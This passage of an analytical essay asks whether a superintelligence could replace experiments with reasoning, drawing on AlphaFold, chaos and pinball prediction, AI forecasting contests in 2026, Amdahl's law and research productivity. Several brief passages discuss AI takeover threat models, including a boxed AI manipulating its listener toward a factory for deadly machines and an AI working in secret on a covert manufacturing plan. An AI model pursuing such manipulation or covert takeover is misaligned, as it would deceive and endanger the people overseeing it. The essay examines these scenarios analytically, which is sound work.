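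Much of the progress since that exchange has come from machine learning. titotal had expected learned models to make simulations faster but no more accurate, because they were trained on the results of density functional theory and reproduced its errors. In 2025 Microsoft researchers avoided this problem for small molecules by training a neural network, Skala, on very accurate calculations that took a great deal of computation. Skala replaces the approximate formula in density functional theory. It predicted the energy needed to pull small molecules apart about as accurately as chemists usually require, with roughly as much computation as the ordinary method. The training data came from calculation rather than from a laboratory, so this is a case of thought replacing measurement. It does not show that the same approach will work for band gaps in crystals, or for something as large as a protein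 machine.

Another way to make progress is to choose an easier problem. An engineer doesn't have to predict how every material or molecule behaves, and can look for a design whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Similarly, a person who needs to hit a target drops a stone rather than a leaf, because where a leaf will land is very hard to predict. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a tiny computer made of sliding diamond rods, which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed in 1992. Drexler didn't think this was the best kind of computer, but he could analyse it more easily than an electronic one.

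An engineer can also leave a wide margin for error. The same supplement describes Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a microscopic diamond tank that stores oxygen under pressure. Freitas calculated that the tank would withstand 100,000 atmospheres and proposed filling it to 1,000. The tank would hold even if his calculation were wrong by a factor of ten, while an error that large in an LED's band gap would make the LED useless.

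This is a strong reply to titotal, because his figures describe how hard it is to predict an arbitrary material. But an engineer can choose only the device. The tank would still have to survive in blood, whose chemistry nobody designed to be predictable, and someone would first have to find a way to make it. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a first design for something so new and complex will almost certainly run into trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to fix such trouble with fairly little testing. They may be right, but Freitas's cell and Drexler's computer are not evidence for this, because nobody has built either one.

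### AlphaFold and the archive

Both sides claim AlphaFold as evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky recalls that when he said in 2008 that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, people asked how he knew the problem was solvable. Even he argued only that it could do this for specially chosen proteins, which would be easier than natural ones.

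The doubters had some grounds. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) repeats the biologist Cyrus Levinthal's argument that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has at least 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes. Trying 10¹⁵ of them every second would take about 10⁷³ years. Yet some proteins fold within milliseconds, because the forces between their parts guide them, so they never pass through most of the possible shapes. Levinthal's number rules out checking every shape but not finding a shortcut, and the same is true of the 10⁸⁴ numbers for salt.

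In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet published. The company's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives the system's median score as 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

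AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from data rather than simulating them from first principles, which Jumper and colleagues describe as intractable even for proteins of moderate size. The data were shapes that laboratories had already determined and the amino acid sequences of billions of proteins, most of unknown shape. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. AlphaFold was substantially less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

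AlphaFold learned from protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists founded in 1971. It trained on structures released by the end of April 2018, when the archive held roughly 140,000 entries, based on the year-end counts in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* (136,161 for 2017 and 147,330 for 2018). DeepMind's announcement gives a figure of about 170,000, which is closer to the archive's size when the company wrote it. Many entries cover the same protein. Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins at around 100,000 and say that a single structure can take months or years of work. By March 2026 the archive held 250,441 entries, according to wwPDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone*. About 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*, and *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that repeating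 the experiments would cost around $19 billion.

AlphaFold would have been impossible without this laboratory work, but the archive was open to everyone, and for decades nobody could get nearly as much out of it. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports more than 214 million predicted structures, or about 1,500 for every laboratory structure available for training. Not all of them are reliable, but AlphaFold estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is.

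DeepMind's researchers also trained AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes nobody knew. They used an early version of the program to predict about 350,000 of these shapes, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on a mixture of these and structures determined in the laboratory. This made AlphaFold considerably more accurate without any new experiments.

### Where the archive runs out

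AlphaFold is much worse at questions that the archive doesn't cover. Balasco and colleagues tested it on a small protein for which other scientists had measured the effect of changing each amino acid. AlphaFold still predicted the normal shape when they combined up to eight changes, any one of which could destroy the protein's structure in the laboratory.

Newer programs, which predict how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, have a similar weakness. In tests described in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, researchers altered the pocket where the molecule binds so that the molecule should no longer fit, but the programs tended to put it there anyway. *Beyond rigid docking*, a review of the field, adds that AlphaFold 3 often gives high confidence scores to physically implausible results, and suggests that such programs rely more on patterns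 in their training data than on the physics of how molecules interact.

A likely reason is that the archive contains proteins whose structures researchers could determine, and hardly any that failed to fold. A student who had seen only photographs of standing bridges would know what bridges look like but have little idea which ones fall down. A more intelligent student might do better by studying physics, but photographs of collapsed bridges would help too. Microsoft researchers used both approaches to build BioEmu, a 2025 program that predicts how proteins move and how stable they are, training it on long physical simulations and hundreds of thousands of laboratory measurements of stability.

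This matters for the mail-order plan because a tiny factory would need proteins unlike any in nature, working together in ways nobody has measured. But the engineer's advantage applies here too. Balasco and colleagues note that designing proteins with a desired shape has proved relatively easy compared with predicting the shapes of natural ones, which evolution has repeatedly modified for different purposes.

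AlphaFold also allows a rough estimate of how much less data a better reasoner could have needed. Researchers outside DeepMind built a copy, OpenFold, and found that retraining it on a random sample of about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the total, gave most of the accuracy. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 entries in 1999. Many of those were near-duplicates, and biologists then had far fewer protein sequences to work with, so a comparable dataset probably came some years later. Even so, a superintelligence might have predicted protein structures accurately a decade or more before DeepMind did. This would have been much harder in 1976, when the archive contained 13 structures.

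## How far the future can be predicted, and whether it must be

AlphaFold could learn from old measurements partly because a protein usually folds in the same way each time. The weather never repeats so exactly, and no one could use a record of every storm since 1850 to predict where it will rain in three weeks. If much of the world is like the weather, a superintelligence could have all the data and know all the laws and still be unable to predict events far ahead.

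The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that nobody can measure the present exactly, and that in a chaotic system, such as Amodei's three orbiting bodies, tiny errors grow so fast that long-range prediction fails.

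### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a simple case with only the three round bumpers at the top of a pinball table. Each has a radius, R, of 2 centimetres, and the gap between any two, L, is 5 centimetres. The table is flat and frictionless and the ball bounces perfectly, so anyone who knew exactly where the ball started could trace its path with a ruler and compass.

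Suppose that two balls travel side by side towards a bumper, a tiny distance d apart. The bumper is curved, so they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next bumper, the distance between them has grown to at least

2L/R × d = (2 × 5)/2 × d = 5d.

Every further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five again. An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide. If that is the uncertainty about where the ball starts, then after 12 bounces it has grown to

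5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres.

This is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it.

Each thousandfold improvement in measuring the ball's starting position extends the forecast by only about four bounces. Someone who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after three or four bounces. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast to seven or eight bounces, and another thousandfold improvement, to the width of an atom, extends it to twelve.

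Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics limits any intelligence to predicting 12 bounces is too strict. The uncertainty principle would allow the centre of an 80-gram steel ball to have a position definite to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, although no real table is smooth or still enough for that to matter. But the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, and 5¹⁰ is about ten million, so the extra precision would add only ten more predictable bounces.

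Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Their main real-world example is the weather, which simulations can forecast for about ten days. After that, they say, the simulations are less accurate than the average for the time of year. The averages remain useful. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Madrid on a particular day next July, but a farmer there can still plan for a dry summer. In some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably, which makes them a less reliable guide.

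AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) doesn't claim that intelligence is useless in chaotic systems, or that most tasks are like pinball. It contrasts pinball with noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly, and with chess, where machines have been far better than people for decades. It also describes a kind of story that chaos does rule out. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, setting off a chain of events that ends, as the AI foresaw, in a factory for deadly machines. Somewhere along such a chain, a gust of wind or a passing mood will change the outcome. AI Impacts acknowledges that few people who worry about AI rely on stories like this one.

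### Steering instead of forecasting

Good pinball players score far more than beginners, although they can't forecast 12 bounces either. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoid the bumpers as much as possible. His critics thought this undermined his argument. He had proved that nobody can forecast the ball's path among the bumpers, but players can score well without such forecasts.

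A player who could touch the ball would not need to predict far ahead, even among the bumpers. Suppose that a camera shows the ball's position to within a millimetre, and a magnet can nudge the ball between bounces. If the ball hits a bumper fairly squarely, the error grows to about 5 millimetres by the next one, but the player can look again and correct it, so the hundredth bounce is no harder than the first. To forecast all hundred bounces in advance, the player would need to know the starting position about 5¹⁰⁰, or 10⁷⁰, times more precisely than the final one.

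People often control unstable things this way. A child balancing a broom on one hand doesn't know where it will be leaning in ten seconds and doesn't need to, because fast reactions can make up for poor predictions. Sometimes no prediction is necessary. A rigid pendulum will stand upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down quickly enough.

The sensitivity that ruins forecasts also makes small pushes powerful, because a nudge to the ball grows fivefold at each bounce, just as an error does. But to use this, the player has to know which way to push and keep checking. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust the seeding every day. If they stopped, the weather would soon drift from the course they intended.

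So an agent that steers needs sensors and something to push with, and each look at the ball is an experiment in the broad sense. This part of the critics' reply shows that an AI with regular access to the world could achieve a great deal without long-range forecasts, but it doesn't help the AI in the original thought experiment, which works everything out in advance.

An agent can choose a plan that works however the unpredictable part turns out. Nobody knows months ahead where a hurricane will come ashore, but a government can reduce the damage wherever it lands by ending subsidies for houses on exposed beaches. Somebody who only wanted a high score at pinball could open the back of the machine and change the score, without predicting where the ball will go. But a person who needs a particular candidate to win a close election still depends on what the voters do.

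In a conflict, both sides face the same limits on prediction. Critics note that the argument from chaos applies to humans too, yet humans have flown to the Moon and live in Antarctica. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the useful patterns in the world, leaving only noise for the machine to discover. Nobody has shown this, and it would be surprising at this point in the history of science.

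A shared limit doesn't make the two sides equal, either. In June 1944 Allied meteorologists spotted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters, who had fewer reports from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to last, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. Neither side could have forecast the weather a month ahead, but the Allies needed only a day or two. (They owed this advantage mostly to better data, rather than to cleverer meteorologists.)

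### Irreducible error in human affairs

People, unlike pinballs, react to forecasts, which makes politics harder to predict. Brenner (2026) writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain, whereas governments watch one another and adjust. If a country's spies correctly predict an invasion, its army may reinforce the border, and the invasion may never come. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, concludes that political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts.

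He also gives an example of missing data. In 1962 the United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Better reasoning might have made the analysts less sure, but it couldn't have replaced the photographs.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which remains because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict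 the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Like Chollet, they expect a ceiling near the human level, but only at certain tasks, and they accept that AI can far surpass people at others, such as chess.

A bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time illustrates irreducible error. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who always gives heads a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. Someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and someone who says 70 per cent averages 0.21, which no amount of thought can lower.

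However, a machine with a high-speed camera could lower the error in predicting a coin toss by working out how the coin would land while it was still in the air. The error is irreducible only given what the forecaster knows, and an AI that reads millions of documents in dozens of languages may know far more than a human forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore partly about how much an AI would learn from the extra documents.

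Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is hard to make precise, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for people's well-known minor weaknesses. One is poor calibration, meaning that things they call 70 per cent likely don't happen 70 per cent of the time. An AI might win a contest just by avoiding such mistakes.

### The contests of 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). No AI had won the Cup before. It is run by Metaculus, a website where people and machines forecast events such as elections, company results and wars. On 20 August, a program called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written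 a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but said in August that they were close.

The Cup is a poor measure of small differences in skill, since the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck matters a great deal, and that humans had taken the top two places in the previous season.

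Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as many computer programs (bots). Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 it hid the professionals' answers so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, to avoid choosing ones that had only been lucky on the shared questions. It then combined each group's forecasts into one team forecast, usually by taking the median, and compared the teams on 99 questions.

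For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(p/q),

where p is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the professionals gave to it. If the professionals said 70 per cent and the bots 60 per cent, and the event happened, the bots score about −15. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, as if the professionals had given 50 per cent to whatever happened and the bots only 41 per cent. The bots' average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer score is like 50 per cent against 49.9. If the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time.

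The 20-point gap was measured about a year before the 0.26-point one, and most of the change came between the 2025 contest and spring 2026. The bots had not been catching up steadily before that. Wilson gives their scores in the four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. The best individual people also kept an edge over the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

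A second test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, although people forecast better in teams. It adds that many of the questions were about things such as share prices and temperatures, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result,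 but its objections are reasonable.

Copying may be a bigger problem. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and shows the AI systems the current price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, were almost perfectly correlated with these prices (0.994). *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably did better. A system that repeats the market's estimate can match good human forecasters without much judgement of its own.

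### What a tie can and cannot show

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since by summer 2026 the bots had matched the professional team but not beaten it. The tie could mean that both sides have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the bots are still improving and will overtake the team. A result from one point in time can't distinguish between these. The bots may also learn so much from human forecasts and betting odds that they stay near the human level, even though better forecasts are possible.

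Scott Alexander discusses the first two possibilities in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* and thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people. Daniel Reeves makes the opposing case. A 2010 study he co-wrote on sports results and cinema takings found that prediction markets were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models, so perhaps there was little left to predict.

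Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example by capping teams' wages so that no club can buy all the best players. Geopolitics has many easier questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. He calculates that Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on a guess of 50 per cent by about three times as much as the markets did in sport. This shows that sport is a bad guide to how predictable geopolitics is, but the professionals might still be predicting it as well as anyone can.

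Other human forecasters provide better evidence that professionals have not reached the limit of prediction. On a scale where the average person scores 0, a professional 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, Alexander puts the best human team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50. The higher figure comes from the team's own account of its record, which is partly an advertisement. But any group that could reliably beat the professionals using public information would show that better forecasts are possible.

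Alexander then guesses how high an AI might score. If it improved on the best people by as much as the markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier forecasters, it would score 65. If the best people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from perfect chess, the AI would score 85. These are analogies, and forecasting may not follow any of them.

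Alexander illustrates the scores with an event that a prediction market puts at 50 per cent and that later happens. The three imagined AIs would give it 54, 56 and 62 per cent on average. These gains are bigger than they look. Suppose an AI gives 75 per cent to one outcome every time and is right three times out of four. It gives the true outcome 75 per cent three times and 25 per cent once, an average of 62.5 per cent. So the best of the three AIs could correctly call about three quarters of the questions that the market put at 50 per cent.

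Later contests could settle some of this. A large and lasting lead for the machines on new questions would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. One season might be enough to show a large lead, as it was when the professionals led by 20 points, but a small lead would take much longer to detect. In spring 2026, with 99 questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing it to 1 point would take about 3.6² × 99, or roughly 1,300 questions.

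If AI forecasts remain about as accurate as human ones through several generations of much stronger models, a ceiling on accuracy will become more likely. But models could also match people by copying them, so organisers would have to hide both human forecasts and market prices. They could also give a weaker and a stronger model the same files, then add more documents, and compare how much the stronger model and the extra documents each improve the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least replace the old human results.

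All these contests test forecasters who don't try to influence the events they predict. An AI with a plan would need to know what will happen if it acts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still have to test. One example is forecasting how a Democratic election victory would change the chances of a stock market crash. These forecasts are hard to score because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won. An AI choosing between plans would have the same trouble learning from the ones it rejected, but it could favour plans whose early steps need few resources and are easy to reverse.

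## How much thinking can speed up research when tests take time

When an AI can't predict a result, it has to run a test and wait. A formula from computing shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose that a share p of the time a job takes becomes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, whose 1967 argument about computers with several processors is the basis for it. The speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

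In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast car would leave the hour in the shop, so no car can make the trip more than three times as fast.

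Suppose a research project takes ten years. Five are spent thinking and five on ten six-month tests, each of which can be designed only after the previous test's result is in. Thinking ten times faster saves four and a half years. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the five years of thought to less than two days, but that saves only about another six months, because the tests still take five years.

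Amdahl's law treats those five years as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this, because better thinking can sometimes replace a test. If the project needed only three tests, it would take about a year and a half. Working out how to do without the other seven might take much more thought, but a mind 1,000 times faster than ours could do ten times the original project's thinking in about 18 days.

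Once thinking is fast, making it even faster saves little time compared with running fewer tests. Someone who agrees with Kelly will expect the number of tests to stay close to ten, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fall far below that.

### Choosing the right hypothesis

Projects need many tests partly because most hypotheses are wrong. If a project requires three correct hypotheses, researchers who guess right 30 per cent of the time need ten tests on average, while researchers who always guessed right would need three.

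Luuk's model works this way, with intelligence β as the chance of picking the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. Luuk calls a researcher with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 ordinary. If a fraction r of hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent researcher is faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r).

This is about 1.7 if half of all hypotheses are productive, and about 4.8 if one in ten is. It approaches 9 as productive hypotheses become very rare.

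Luuk also ran simulations in which researchers had to find productive hypotheses among 100 real ones and a varying number of decoys, which never led anywhere. Researchers could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A quick test took one unit of time and a slow test took 100. In some versions, ten of the most important hypotheses also needed somebody's approval, which made quick tests of them take 20 times as long and slow tests five times as long. The table gives the researchers' average finishing time over 100 runs.

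| Simulated project | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no decoys, quick tests | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| Most facts known, 3 decoys per real hypothesis, quick tests | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Few facts known, 9 decoys per real hypothesis, quick tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Few facts known, 9 decoys per real hypothesis, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
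| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Adding decoys makes the ordinary researcher take more than four times as long but barely affects the superintelligent one. Intelligence therefore looks most impressive on hard problems, mainly because ordinary researchers waste so much time on them. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a superintelligence to transform the world within days. It has little advantage over us if the remaining problems are easy, and if they are hard, it has a large advantage but still has to wait for any slow tests.

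The perfect researcher's 902 units have a simple explanation. Researchers in the simulations typically confirmed between nine and twelve hypotheses before they finished. Nine slow tests take 900 units, and the perfect researcher wastes almost none. (Luuk also made the hypotheses interact more in the slow case, so it differs from the quick one in more than the length of a test.)

When tests are quick, approvals make the superintelligent researcher take almost five times as long, but the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long. Amdahl's law predicts this difference, because a fixed delay lengthens the total by a larger factor when the rest of the work takes less time.

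### What the model leaves out

Luuk also tried values lower than 0.1 for the ordinary researcher. A value of 0.009 raises the limit from nine to 100, and 0.0009 raises it to 1,000. With slow tests, the superintelligent researcher was 55 times as fast as a researcher at 0.009 and 82 times as fast as one at 0.0009. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale, so we can't use the model to work out how much faster a superintelligence would be than they are.

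The time that the perfect researcher needs doesn't depend on the value for ordinary researchers, so it is better evidence for Luuk's argument. But it depends on another odd assumption. In the simulation, the perfect researcher knows how much each hypothesis will help before testing it. Luuk points out that this is far too generous, since no real researcher could know that much. Yet the perfect researcher still has to test every useful hypothesis separately. An engineer who already knew that nine design changes would work could make all nine and test the finished machine once.

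Luuk would reply that discoveries build on one another. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have come up with the theory of relativity. Luuk says he lacked, among other things, algebraic notation, calculus, detailed records of the planets' movements and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find the effect that the Earth's motion was supposed to have on the speed of light. The last two required observation, but mathematicians developed algebra and calculus by thinking, and a mind 10,000 times as fast as ours might have developed them in a few months.

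Luuk calls the fixed length of a test the model's "strongest structural commitment" and argues that a new method of testing is itself a hypothesis that needs testing. That is true, but a new method may save more time than it takes to develop and check. Suppose the team on the ten-year project spends a year on a method that cuts each test from six months to a week. The ten tests then take ten weeks, and the total wait, including the year of development, falls from five years to about 14 months. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulations don't capture this.

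Such shortcuts are easier to find for some tests than for others. Luuk, who works at Pfizer, says that making a new molecule takes days to weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. An AI might replace the toxicity test with a quicker one, but it is harder to see how anyone could find out in a month whether a drug causes harm after five years.

Running tests in parallel also saves time, and it needs less intelligence. A laboratory that could test all 1,000 hypotheses at once would find every productive one in a single round, however badly its staff guessed, unless some hypotheses could be tested only after others. Luuk notes that if tests were cheap and fast enough, researchers could try everything, and intelligence would add little. Choosing well is therefore most valuable to someone who can run only a few tests, as might be the case for an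 AI working in secret.

### How many tests better choices save

In some laboratories, known as self-driving laboratories, an algorithm already picks each experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next one. Most use Bayesian optimisation, in which the algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome at every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm then chooses a setting to test that looks either promising or informative, and updates the model with the result.

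*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published comparisons between such methods and simpler ones, usually random choice. In the median comparison, the software reached a given result with a sixth as many experiments. The reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold and tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

Dividing the number of tests in the imaginary project by six would leave less than a year of waiting. But scientists don't choose their experiments at random, so the saving over people can be much smaller. In one simulated search for the best temperature at which to make a material, the software needed ten trials and experts needed 13 or 14, about 1.3 times as many. At that ratio, the project's tests would still take almost four years.

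The software had a bigger advantage on a harder problem. It competed with 50 expert chemists to find the conditions that gave the highest yield from a chemical reaction, with ten dimensions to search. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they already knew some chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A superintelligence could presumably combine the chemists' knowledge with the software's skill at learning from results, so it should do better than either.

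Prior knowledge can also come from simulation. In another comparison that Adesiji and colleagues list, researchers used software to design a tough structure. Software that began with a simulation of how the structure would bend and break needed a tenth as many physical experiments as software that began without one. This is a measured example of the trade that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, although the physics of bending is much better understood than the biology of a cell.

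These figures are only a rough guide. Most of the comparisons look up the results of old experiments in a table instead of running new ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish a comparison in which their software does worse. The software also searches only the options people give it. It can find the best temperature for a reaction but can't suggest a different reaction, and a much better mind might save the most work by doing that.

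Running fewer experiments also doesn't always save time. A laboratory with enough equipment could run 60 random experiments at once and finish in six months. Software that required only ten experiments, but needed each result before choosing the next, would take five years. Researchers can compromise by letting the software choose several experiments at a time.

### Eighteen times the effort

People often cite the history of computer chips to argue that research gets harder however clever the researchers are. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that by 2014 the industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up this pace as it had in 1971. Each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much growth, a fall of 6.8 per cent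 a year. They found similar declines in other fields, including about 5 per cent a year in research on crop yields.

Sokolsky concluded in *Contra EY* that even a superhuman AI could not get round this problem, and would probably need exponentially growing resources. That conclusion depends on which resources the industry needs. If it mainly needed more thinking, AI could supply it quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase would take about 11 months instead of 43 years. If the industry mainly needed more laboratories and machines, the increase would take much longer.

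The figure of 18 is also uncertain, because Bloom and colleagues got anything from 8 to 352 depending on which companies' spending they counted. The highest figures cover only Intel, or Intel and its rival AMD, and are so high mostly because those companies were small in 1971. The 18-fold rise is in research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, not in the number of people, so a new microscope counts as extra researchers.

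The definition of constant progress also matters. Each doubling adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier doublings combined, so the researchers were aiming for a larger absolute gain every time. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

None of this tells us what smarter researchers would have achieved, because the industry never had a much smarter workforce to compare with the one it had. What we can see is that adding more people of roughly human ability brought diminishing returns. Part of the reason may be that people duplicate one another's work, which is a problem of numbers and not of intelligence. If we allow for this with the value that Bloom and colleagues try as a check, λ = 0.75, the increase in useful effort shrinks from 18-fold to

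18^0.75 ≈ 8.7.

Many copies of an AI could also duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for in its model of AI research. One much better researcher would duplicate less work than many weaker ones.

The average researcher may also have become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, as research expanded to include people who would once have done other work. They measure ability indirectly, from earnings, but they also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded PhD programmes. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from less able researchers rather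 than harder problems.

We can't correct for this by halving the 18-fold figure. Bloom and colleagues' measure already gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less. But the estimate suggests that ability still makes a large difference to research, which would be surprising if scientists were close to a ceiling on useful intelligence.

### When equipment runs short

Another explanation is that researchers have plenty of ideas but too little equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, studied American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and found that equipment and researchers complement each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits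 output however much of the other is added. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

Growiec and colleagues estimate it at 0.7 to 0.8. Suppose that it is 0.75 and that equipment and researchers start out equally important. If the number of researchers rises by a factor of L while equipment stays the same, output rises by a factor of

(0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−1/3))^(−3).

A thousand times as many researchers would then produce only about six times as much, and no number of them could produce more than eight times as much. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's main formula, where the elasticity is 1, a thousand times as much thinking makes research about 126 times as productive. A small difference in the elasticity therefore greatly changes forecasts about AI.

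*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* also emphasises inputs other than labour, such as equipment, and attributes at least 77 per cent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to increases in these inputs. Both results fit Amodei's view that other things run short when intelligence is plentiful. But they describe what happened when research organisations hired more people, and a much more capable researcher might find ways to do the same work with cheaper equipment.

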